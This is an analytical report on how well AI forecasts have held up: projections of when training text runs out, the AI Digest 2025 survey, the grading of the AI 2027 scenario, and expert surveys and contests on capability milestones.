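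Training datasets were growing much faster. The largest held 2 trillion words in October 2022, and the record size had doubled every 15.8 months. The team projected dataset sizes in two ways. The first continued that growth, and the second used forecasts of training compute and the rule that the best dataset size rises with the square root of compute. The table gives the median year in which each projection reaches the stock, with 90% intervals. A date of 2024.5 means the middle of 2024.

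| Data | Past growth continues | Growth follows compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.6–2025.8) | 2024.1 (2023.2–2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4–2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6–2048.9) |
| Images | 2046 (2037–2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032–2049.8) |

### Where the curves meet

If the stock stays constant, the calculation is short:

Months until the stock is used = doubling time × log₂(stock ÷ largest dataset)

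In October 2022 the stock of high-quality text was 4.5 times the size of the largest dataset, so the dataset would have to double 2.17 times to match it. At 15.8 months per doubling, that would take 34 months, until August 2025. Growth in the stock adds about three months. The paper's median is more than a year earlier than the date these published central values give. The team worked with whole probability distributions, which may explain part of the difference.

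If the stock was really 18 trillion words, the ratio becomes 9, or 3.17 doublings, and the date moves to December 2026. Doubling the stock always adds one doubling time, however large the stock was. A thousandfold error therefore adds only ten doublings, or about 13 years. That is how the team could be unsure of the low-quality stock by a factor of a thousand and still give an interval of only 11 years for its exhaustion.

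The growth rate of datasets matters at least as much as the size of the stock. The paper's 90% interval for the doubling time ran from 11.2 to 20.9 months. With the stock fixed at 9 trillion words, text would run out in October 2024 at the short end and July 2026 at the long end. That spread is wider than a factor-of-two error in the stock would cause.

### The 2024 revision

In June 2024 Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) published a revision under the same main title. They now counted in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads, each about 0.8 of an English word. Their estimate of the usable stock rose from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

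Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, explains that two assumptions had changed. The first paper had assumed that good datasets were about half web pages and half curated material such as books. Later experiments found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text. Because there are far more of these pages, this raised the estimate fivefold. Other experiments found that a model can be trained on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

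A thirtyfold increase in the estimated stock, or 4.9 doublings, would have delayed exhaustion by six and a half years at the 2022 growth rate. The central date moved only from 2024 to 2028, mainly because datasets had grown faster than expected. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* puts their growth at 2.7-fold a year, a doubling time of 8.4 months. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, one-twentieth of the new stock estimate of 300 trillion. If datasets kept growing 2.7-fold a year from there, the largest would match the entire stock in April 2027. Doubling the stock to 600 trillion would delay this only to January 2028.

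Villalobos and colleagues estimated that adding social media and private messages could bring the raw stock of text to 3,000 trillion tokens. Even if companies could legally use all of it, that would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

The date also depends on how developers use their compute. Many overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more text than is optimal for training alone, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Epoch AI calculated that developers would use the whole stock of text by 2027 if they overtrained by a factor of five, and by 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100. Llama 3's factor was about ten.

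### What developers have disclosed

The table compares the sizes of three large disclosed datasets with two trends, all in trillions of tokens. One trend extends the 2022 figures, converted to tokens, and the other starts from Llama 3 and grows 2.7-fold a year.

| Model | Disclosed | 2022 trend | Faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, April 2024 | 15 | 5.5 | 15 |
| Qwen3, April 2025 | 36 | 9.3 | 41 |
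| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, June 2026 | 33 | 17 | 129 |

The 2022 trend was too low by a factor of four in 2025 and by a factor of two in 2026. The faster trend was nearly right in 2025 but too high by a factor of four in 2026. Disclosed datasets stopped growing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the largest 2026 dataset in the table, and others from this year are smaller. Reflection trained its first open model on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) reports 19.7 trillion and *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion.

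Published dataset sizes are weak evidence about the largest datasets, because the leading American companies rarely release them. Epoch AI's table of dataset sizes runs to August 2025 and has no entry for any Claude or Gemini model. It lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, four times the next-largest entry. The 150 trillion figure is probably an estimate, since the smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day is listed at 23 trillion. If the figure is right, OpenAI had already used half of the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens.

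Even developers who publish a total say little about what is in it. DeepSeek named no datasets or licence sources, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. NVIDIA, which hosts DeepSeek's model, lists its training data only as "More than 10 Trillion Tokens". The amount of text in a token also varies. Motif's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, can put several words into one token, so Motif's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with the other tokenizers its developers tested.

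Training compute gives a rough estimate of the size of undisclosed datasets. Epoch AI calculated that 300 trillion tokens would be enough for an optimally balanced run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest known run, used a hundredth of that compute, so by the square-root rule it needed about a tenth of the text, or 30 trillion tokens. That is close to the size of the largest disclosed datasets. xAI may have used more if it favoured a smaller model, or less if much of the compute went to later stages of training.

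### Why nothing ran out in 2024

Training datasets exceeded the 2022 paper's estimate of the stock of high-quality text when it forecast they would. Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, between the paper's two median dates, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 12 trillion words, more than the paper's estimate of 9 trillion. A year later, Qwen3's dataset was well above the top of the paper's interval for the stock. The paper's mistake was its definition of usable text, which left out most of the web.

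Better selection then made each token more useful. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public training methods from the same years, and trained small models with each combination. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, while better model design and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP and the tests were easy, so the ratio may differ for large models. But the result suggests that token counts don't measure much of what developers gained from data.

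Training on the same text more than once can make up for a limited supply, but only to a point. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the main earlier result, that about four passes over the same text work almost as well as new text, gains continue to roughly 16 passes, and they end at about 40. Results were less encouraging in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), where models with 300 million parameters started to memorize a 200-million-token dataset after too many passes. Making the models larger barely helped, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that stronger penalties against memorization, and combining several models, continue to bring gains beyond that point. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the value of reused text depends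 on model size and the amount of text per parameter, so four passes is not a fixed limit.

Synthetic data, which is text written by AI models, was the largest unknown in 2022. The team acknowledged that it could make the stock of text "virtually infinite" but didn't know how useful it would be. Developers now use it on a large scale. Solar Open's makers generated 4.5 trillion tokens with other models because good Korean text was scarce, and synthetic text reached 64% of the mix in later phases of training. *AI in 2030* estimates that OpenAI's models were already writing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. That is about 36 trillion a year, as much as the largest disclosed dataset apart from the doubtful gpt-oss entry. Most of this text was presumably answers to customers, and a model trained on generated text may learn little that the model that wrote it did not know. Synthetic data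 works best where software can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming.

Reinforcement learning needs even less human text. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 to reason using tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, and that the model generated trillions of tokens in attempting them. Reflection's Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks during four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips. Its scores rose with compute and showed no sign of a plateau. A developer can therefore use far more compute without adding any web text, which the calculation for 2024 did not account for.

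### Is text a constraint now?

Some researchers still think data will be the final limit. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that compute can't remain the bottleneck because it grows exponentially while web text grows roughly linearly. The argument is sound for new web text, but it doesn't include a date when data would become the bottleneck, and AI-generated data can grow with compute.

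The shortage of training text is easiest to see in particular languages and subjects. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (钛媒体, July 2026) reports that AI companies have been buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies. The data supplier Snorkel AI increased its revenue 18-fold and reached a valuation of more than $3.5 billion, according to 姚's *大模型竞争进入下半场* (2026).

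That is still a tiny fraction of the roughly $800 billion the five big cloud companies are spending this year. Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that if text became the bottleneck, leading developers would start spending more on data than on compute. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

姚 also repeats the 2026–2032 range as the period when good public text will be nearly exhausted. The forecasters did not expect AI progress to stop then. *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), their summary of the first paper, called their assumptions "unrealistic" and put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%, based on a poll of Epoch AI staff. A comment on *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures* described a similar view within the group as based more on intuition than on research. That intuition has held up better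 than the headline date. In 2024 the forecasters wrote that even with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could deliver gains equivalent to up to another two orders of magnitude of compute before levelling off.

It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast. If datasets grow 2.7-fold a year from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, they will exhaust the stock of 300 trillion in the second half of 2028, but if they stay at their present size, they will never exhaust it. An outsider can't tell from flat dataset sizes alone whether developers have run short of good text or have found better uses for their compute. Knowing how many times a developer trains on each text would help distinguish the two, because a developer short of text would repeat what it has. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports this number for every source in its model's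 training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which may need much more text, do not publish this number.

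## Forecasts made for 2025: the AI Digest survey and AI 2027

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI's benchmark scores. Two later groups expected much more from AI and made detailed predictions for 2025. One was the 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website of explainers and demonstrations about AI. The other was the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated numbers for compute, coding ability, revenue and more. The survey covered only outputs. The scenario also covered inputs, so its input and output forecasts can be compared over the same months.

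### Who answered the survey

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, when many people were asking whether AI progress had stalled. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland promoted it through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Respondents could skip any question, and between 317 and 380 people answered each numerical question.

Epoch AI and the organizers analyzed the results and found that 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. These views are common among people who work on AI safety and rare elsewhere, so the survey tests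 how well that community forecasts.

### Five benchmarks

For the benchmark questions, respondents forecast the best score by the end of 2025 on five tests related to AI research. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and an engineer's reference solution scores 1, so a model that beats the reference solution scores above 1.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at start of survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
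|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real programming issues from GitHub | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good. The worst, for Cybench, was 20 points too low, whereas a forecast of no change would have been 47 points too low. The crowd also avoided the mistake of the Metaculus forecasters, who had often expected no new records.

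The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, however. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The overall median fell between the two and almost exactly matched the outcome. Even the reviewer from Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, had expected a score clearly above 50%, assuming that models would solve most of the undergraduate-level and graduate-level problems, which make up roughly three-quarters of the benchmark.

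The Cybench forecast was too low for several reasons. Some respondents stressed how hard the test was instead of extending the trend in scores. Many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, because these would attract scrutiny. The survey also gave respondents an outdated record of 35%. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, as Binksmith and colleagues later discovered. If respondents had predicted the same 27-point gain from 45%, they would have forecast 72%, which would have halved the error.

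SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the crowd's forecast was too high. Respondents argued that coding suits reasoning models, that companies train specifically for this test, and that scores usually climb quickly to the ceiling once they pass the middle of the range. But only 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark, so to reach the forecast of 88%, a single model would have needed to match the combined successes of all of them.

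Two of the outcomes are less certain than the table suggests. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have scored higher. An update to OSWorld in July 2025 changed most of its tasks, and about a tenth of the benchmark's tasks depend on live web pages, so the final score comes from a somewhat different test than the one people were forecasting.

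About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals. For the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the outcome, which is close to good calibration, but for revenue only 58% did.

### Why the revenue forecast was half the outcome

Survey respondents forecast the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. They expected more from AI than almost anyone else, but their median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, or 0.28 orders of magnitude, after only a year. Wall Street's forecast of capital spending for the same year was too low by a factor of 1.44.

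A misreading of the question probably explains little of the underestimate. Some respondents may have thought it asked for the whole year's revenue, which is much lower than the annualized December rate for a fast-growing company. But Eli Lifland, who helped design the survey, pointed out that all the past figures in the question were annualized, so anyone who multiplied them by a growth factor would have reached the same answer under either reading. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to the full year.

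The outdated baseline is a better explanation, but how much it explains depends on how forecasters used it. The past figures in the question added up to $4.7 billion, of which $3.6 billion was OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December, the total was $6.4 billion, with OpenAI at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion.

The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the $4.7 billion given in the question, a figure from August 2024. How much of the error came from this old figure depends on whether respondents allowed for its date. If they treated it as current and expected 3.4-fold growth during 2025, they would have forecast $21.8 billion from the correct baseline of $6.4 billion, so the old figure would account for about half of the error on a logarithmic scale. If they allowed for the date, they expected 3.4-fold growth over the 16 months to December 2025, or 2.5-fold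 a year. Applying that rate to the correct baseline also gives $16 billion, so their error came entirely from underestimating growth.

Under either reading, most of the remaining error comes from the growth rate. You and Bye found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Extending the 2024 trend from the correct baseline gives $19.2 billion, which is closer than the crowd's forecast but still too low by a factor of 1.6. Respondents also had OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in total revenue for 2025, which gave anyone who trusted it little reason to forecast $30 billion.

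### Public concern

The crowd made the opposite mistake about public opinion, predicting too large a change. Gallup, the polling company, asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem. In late 2024, about 0.4% gave an answer that Gallup classifies as the advancement of computers or technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the outcome was about 0.6%.

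That forecast was too high by a factor of 3.2, a larger error in orders of magnitude than the one on revenue. A forecast of no change would have been much closer. But the measure is crude. In a poll of a thousand people, the forecast and the outcome differ by only 14 people, and someone who worries a lot about AI may still name the cost of living first. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters just picked a small round number. A handful forecast more than 5%, and some of them expected job losses or safety fears to alarm the public within the year.

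### Ajeya Cotra's answers

Cotra, who made the 2020 biological anchors forecast, finished third in the survey. In a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had registered her answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement made her FrontierMath forecast obsolete.

She forecast revenue of $17 billion. At first she thought she had confused annualized revenue with the year's total, which was close to $17 billion. Then she realized that she must have multiplied the survey's baseline by a growth factor of almost four, so that confusion would not have changed her answer. Multiplying the correct baseline of $6.4 billion by the same factor gives about $24 billion, which is too low by a factor of only 1.3. For her, unlike the median respondent, the wrong baseline may have caused most of the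 error.

Cotra remarked that her errors were the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. The respondents as a group did not fully match either pattern, because they underestimated revenue and, by smaller margins, most of the benchmark scores. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

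### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates coding in early 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. Lifland, one of the five writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through.

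A scenario is harder to grade than a median forecast. The writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for such an event, but their medians were later, as they clarified in a note added in November 2025. So if events move more slowly than the scenario, that doesn't by itself show that they were too optimistic.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario with events using a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that a quantity is changing as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, if a company reaches a given level of revenue six months after publication in the scenario but takes eight months in reality, the multiplier is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75.

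The same number can be used to shift the rest of the scenario, on the assumption that events follow the same path at a different speed:

New date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) ÷ multiplier

Here 2025.25 is the publication date, the beginning of April 2025. A multiplier of 0.65 moves the beginning of 2027 to late 2027, and the end of 2027 to mid-2029.

### What ran ahead and what fell behind

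| Quantity | In the scenario | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Seven separate predictions | – | Mostly on pace |
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Two versions of the trajectory | – | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Behind |
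| Speedup of AI research | – | – | About 0.17 |

Compute is the only input in the table, and it was forecast well, with the possible exception of the largest training run, which may not have grown after early 2025. This is some of the best evidence so far that inputs are easier to forecast than outputs. But the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and companies had already ordered much of the hardware they would install in that time. When professional forecasters predicted 2025 training compute three years ahead, they missed by a factor of 17.

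Like the survey, AI 2027 overestimated progress in coding. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% in a few months, by the middle of 2025, but the score rose by only 2.5 points in that time. The record was still below 85% at the end of the year.

Progress on the time horizon was at 66% of the pace predicted in the graph that the group published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Measured against the curve that the group's model should have produced, progress was at 104% of the predicted pace. The corrected curve is a fairer test of the model, but readers in 2025 saw the original.

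AI 2027 forecast revenue much more accurately than the survey did. Its figure for OpenAI alone was higher than the survey's for three companies combined. AI 2027 was published a few months later and may have used newer data, but it also assumed that growth would remain very fast. Investors reacted later than it predicted, and OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion four months later than in the scenario.

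The last row is about uplift, which is how many times faster AI research goes because researchers use AI. Nobody can observe uplift directly. A randomized trial by METR, published after the scenario, found that programmers in early 2025 took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project therefore lowered its estimate of uplift for early 2025, and its new estimate for the end of that year was about the same as its old one for the beginning. In a reply to a reader, it said that uplift had grown significantly during 2025 and that the scenario's grade was arguably too harsh.

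### Sixty-five percent or eighty-four

The group's main finding was that quantitative progress had been at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. It sorted its 15 predictions into categories, graded each category and averaged the grades, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. If those seven were exactly on pace (100%), the other eight must have averaged 53% for the mean of all 15 to be 75%. If the seven averaged 90%, the other eight averaged 62%. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how much weight compute gets. The group preferred to count compute as one category among several, because most of its uncertainty was about how capable a given amount of compute would make AI. That weighting is sensible for predicting when AI will reach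 some level of ability, but it makes 65% a poor summary of how accurate the scenario was overall.

Applied to the scenario's final year, the different averages give these dates:

| Pace | Coding automation (start of 2027 in the scenario) | Superintelligence (end of 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Summer 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 84% | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

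The choice of average moves the first date by about a year and the second by about a year and a half. The group did not use the 65% row as its forecast either, because it expected growth in compute and research staff to slow. After adjusting for this, it put the period between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

One weak category can also pull the average down a lot. If five equally weighted categories average 65%, for example, dropping one at 17% raises the average to 77%. When critics on the blog Second Thoughts questioned the 65% figure, Lifland replied that the 17% for uplift was unusual because it was an educated guess and mainly reflected a change of mind about the starting level.

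All these numbers compare actual progress with a scenario that was faster than its writers' own medians. The scenario has AI reach the level of a superhuman coder in March 2027. The median of Lifland, one of the writers, was 2030 at the time, which corresponds to about 40% of the scenario's pace or less. Actual progress, at 65% of the scenario's pace, was therefore faster than Lifland had expected.

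### Grading one's own forecasts

The AI Futures Project decided what AI 2027 had predicted, what had happened and how to average the results. Lifland also resolved the questions in the AI Digest survey and chose its scoring method, so he kept his own leaderboard entry anonymous. Three colleagues who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413.

There is little sign that the group skewed the numbers in its own favor. It published a spreadsheet of every prediction, disclosed the error in its graph, and put the lower average in its headline. It also counted its own revised view of uplift against the scenario. But a group that wants to appear well calibrated may benefit from a modestly unfavorable grade, and 65% still supports its main message that very powerful AI could arrive within a few years. An outside grader would have been better, mainly because the grading required so many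 judgment calls.

The qualitative grades are weaker evidence because vague statements are easy to confirm. The group judged that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable and that companies would still find uses for them. It admitted that its description of how companies train models was already true when it was published. A reader complained that the scenario never specified what it meant by models being "frequently" updated. Statements with numbers were easier to prove wrong. For example, the scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group later estimated the real lead at no more than two months.

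### Regrades in 2026

By spring, the group was revising its views in the other direction. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI agents had improved at coding faster than expected over the previous three to five months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

The rise from 65% does not compare like with like, because the AI Futures Project had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 compute predictions from the calculation. Removing a very low benchmark score raises the average, while removing compute predictions that were mostly on pace probably lowers it, so the net effect is unclear. The group also began to grade uplift inside AI companies separately from uplift for the public.

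In the August grades, the scenario's section on early 2026, which covered coding automation, was very accurate, but the section on mid-2026 was mostly wrong. In that section, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring compute, and there was no sign of either. Its estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the measured gap of seven. As in the survey, the largest error was on public concern, because the poll the group used showed no increase. The group wondered whether it had picked a bad measure.

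Uplift was still far behind the scenario in August, but the evidence was inconsistent. METR's newer study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, and METR thought this was too low because people who expected a lot of help from AI were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. Because these estimates are so far apart, a grade for uplift depends as much on which evidence the grader chooses as on the forecast itself.

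Three months later, the grade reversed. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to three times as fast would not be surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast. In August, the chance of this had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

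The November estimate does not prove that the February grade was wrong, because it covers the overall speed of progress at one company, while the grade covered uplift in software research. METR's range is also wide. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, the scenario would probably not be behind reality. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions to the report from many sceptics and from people who now expected advanced AI much sooner. Still, the prediction that had seemed furthest behind in February seemed furthest ahead in November. A single multiplier assumes that progress keeps a steady pace relative to the scenario, and on this measure it did not.

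### Early results for 2026

The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey in January 2026, described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The questions cover benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion up to the end of December. Cotra published her own forecasts for the same date, and some of them can already be checked.

She again seems to have underestimated revenue. Her median for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion, and she gave a 60% chance that it would be between $60 billion and $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion by August. If they kept growing at the same rate, they would end the year at well over $200 billion, far above her median but within her range. The AI Futures Project's scenario was also too low. It had the leading company reach $55 billion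 in 2026, but Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July.

Benchmark forecasts for 2026 look less accurate than those for 2025. Cotra expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. In August the AI Futures Project put the level at 161, slightly below a linear path to her forecast. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 174, so this year's gain is already a third larger than she predicted. She also gave an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems did.

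The widest disagreement is over time horizons. On a trajectory that matches *AI 2027*, models would complete tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% success by the end of 2026. In the spring, when the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel to forecast the same measure. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, about one thirty-fifth of the 120 hours. METR's tasks may be too short to resolve the disagreement precisely.

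## Forecasts of capability milestones, from expert surveys to open mathematics problems

The AI Digest respondents forecast one year ahead. AI researchers have also forecast milestones decades ahead, and one they expected around 2050 was reached in September 2026.

### What AI researchers expected

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The 2016 survey received 352 replies, a 21% response rate (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The 2023 survey received 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

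The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent answered with three year-probability pairs. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% at 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

So the date moved by one year in six years, then by 13 years in 14 months. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but people from the original two answered much like everyone else. A separate survey in 2019, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also found a 50% date of 2060. Its organizers re-surveyed people who had answered in 2016. That group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

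Training compute grew several-fold a year for much of this time, but the experts' predicted dates barely changed until ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The experts seem to have been reacting to what AI could visibly do, even though they knew more than most people about the inputs used to build it.

Respondents' dates for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier dates in 2023 and 11 had later ones, and the average shift was one year. Respondents expected most tasks within a decade, so those dates had less room to move, but a one-year shift in a ten-year wait is still proportionally smaller than a 13-year shift in a 37-year wait.

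### How wording changed the answers

Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. In 2023, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away.

The headline date of 2047 combines the forecasts of the two groups, which were about 2040 and about 2057. The gap between them is wider than the 13-year shift between the surveys. The shift was probably still real, because both surveys mixed the two wordings, and even the later group's wait of 34 years is shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022. Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts.

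A smaller group answered a question about occupations instead of tasks. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier. Occupations are made up of tasks, so this date should be close to the 2047 date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. This group had first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named a job they thought machines would take over last, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to ignore that.

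The 2023 survey therefore gives 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 as the date for human-level AI, depending on how the question was worded. That makes it a poor basis for a safety plan that requires a date accurate to within a few years.

### Milestones with dates

In 2023, researchers also forecast when 39 specific tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could build a system to do it within a year, even if the lab chose not to. This definition makes the forecasts hard to score fairly. If a lab does a task before the forecast date, the forecast was too late. But if no lab has done it by then, perhaps none has tried, so it is almost impossible to show that the forecast was too early.

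Subject to that caution, the near-term forecasts look better than the distant ones. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026. Chatbots could do that by 2023, so the forecast date was about three years too late.

Respondents to the 2023 survey expected the two mathematics tasks to take AI longer to achieve than any of the other 37 tasks. They expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top journal and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. They expected a machine to be able to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years.

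OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems less than three years after the survey. A 50% date allows some chance that a milestone will arrive earlier, but the researchers had placed this task last on their list.

### The MATH and MMLU contest

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a prediction platform. Forecasters predicted the highest AI score on four tests for each of the next four years, with a $5,000 prize pool per question. Two of the tests were MATH and MMLU, which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also used later. The other two covered image and video recognition.

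The best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH. Steinhardt had expected slow progress, so he was surprised that the forecasters predicted 52% by 2025. The first results arrived the following June.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

Both results were above the forecasters' 95th percentile. On MATH, AI made nearly four years of predicted progress in one year. Steinhardt (2022) said in his talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress was "much faster than predicted".

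Google's Minerva set the MATH record. A reader of Steinhardt's review, *AI forecasting one year in*, pointed out that the forecasters had seen results only from GPT-2 and GPT-3, used in simple ways. Nobody had yet tested models on MATH with chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its steps, or self-consistency, in which it answers many times and the most common answer is used. The forecasters were therefore extrapolating from scores lower than the models could have achieved.

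Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecast could be. One participant thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have included the MMLU result, but was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above the 95th percentile.

Forecasters did better the next year. Steinhardt registered his own predictions in July 2022 and compared them with other groups' forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in*. He and the Metaculus crowd did best, followed by the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, its superforecasters, and finally the Hypermind forecasters. A year earlier, he had thought that experts underestimated progress even more than generalists did.

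But the correction was incomplete. Most of the tournament's participants had a chance to see Minerva's score before they made their final forecasts, and the superforecasters still thought the MATH result that later occurred was very unlikely. They had adjusted to the new record but did not expect progress to stay so fast.

Steinhardt's contest also included two questions on computing power, but he left them out of his first review, so we can't tell from it whether the same forecasters were any better at predicting inputs.

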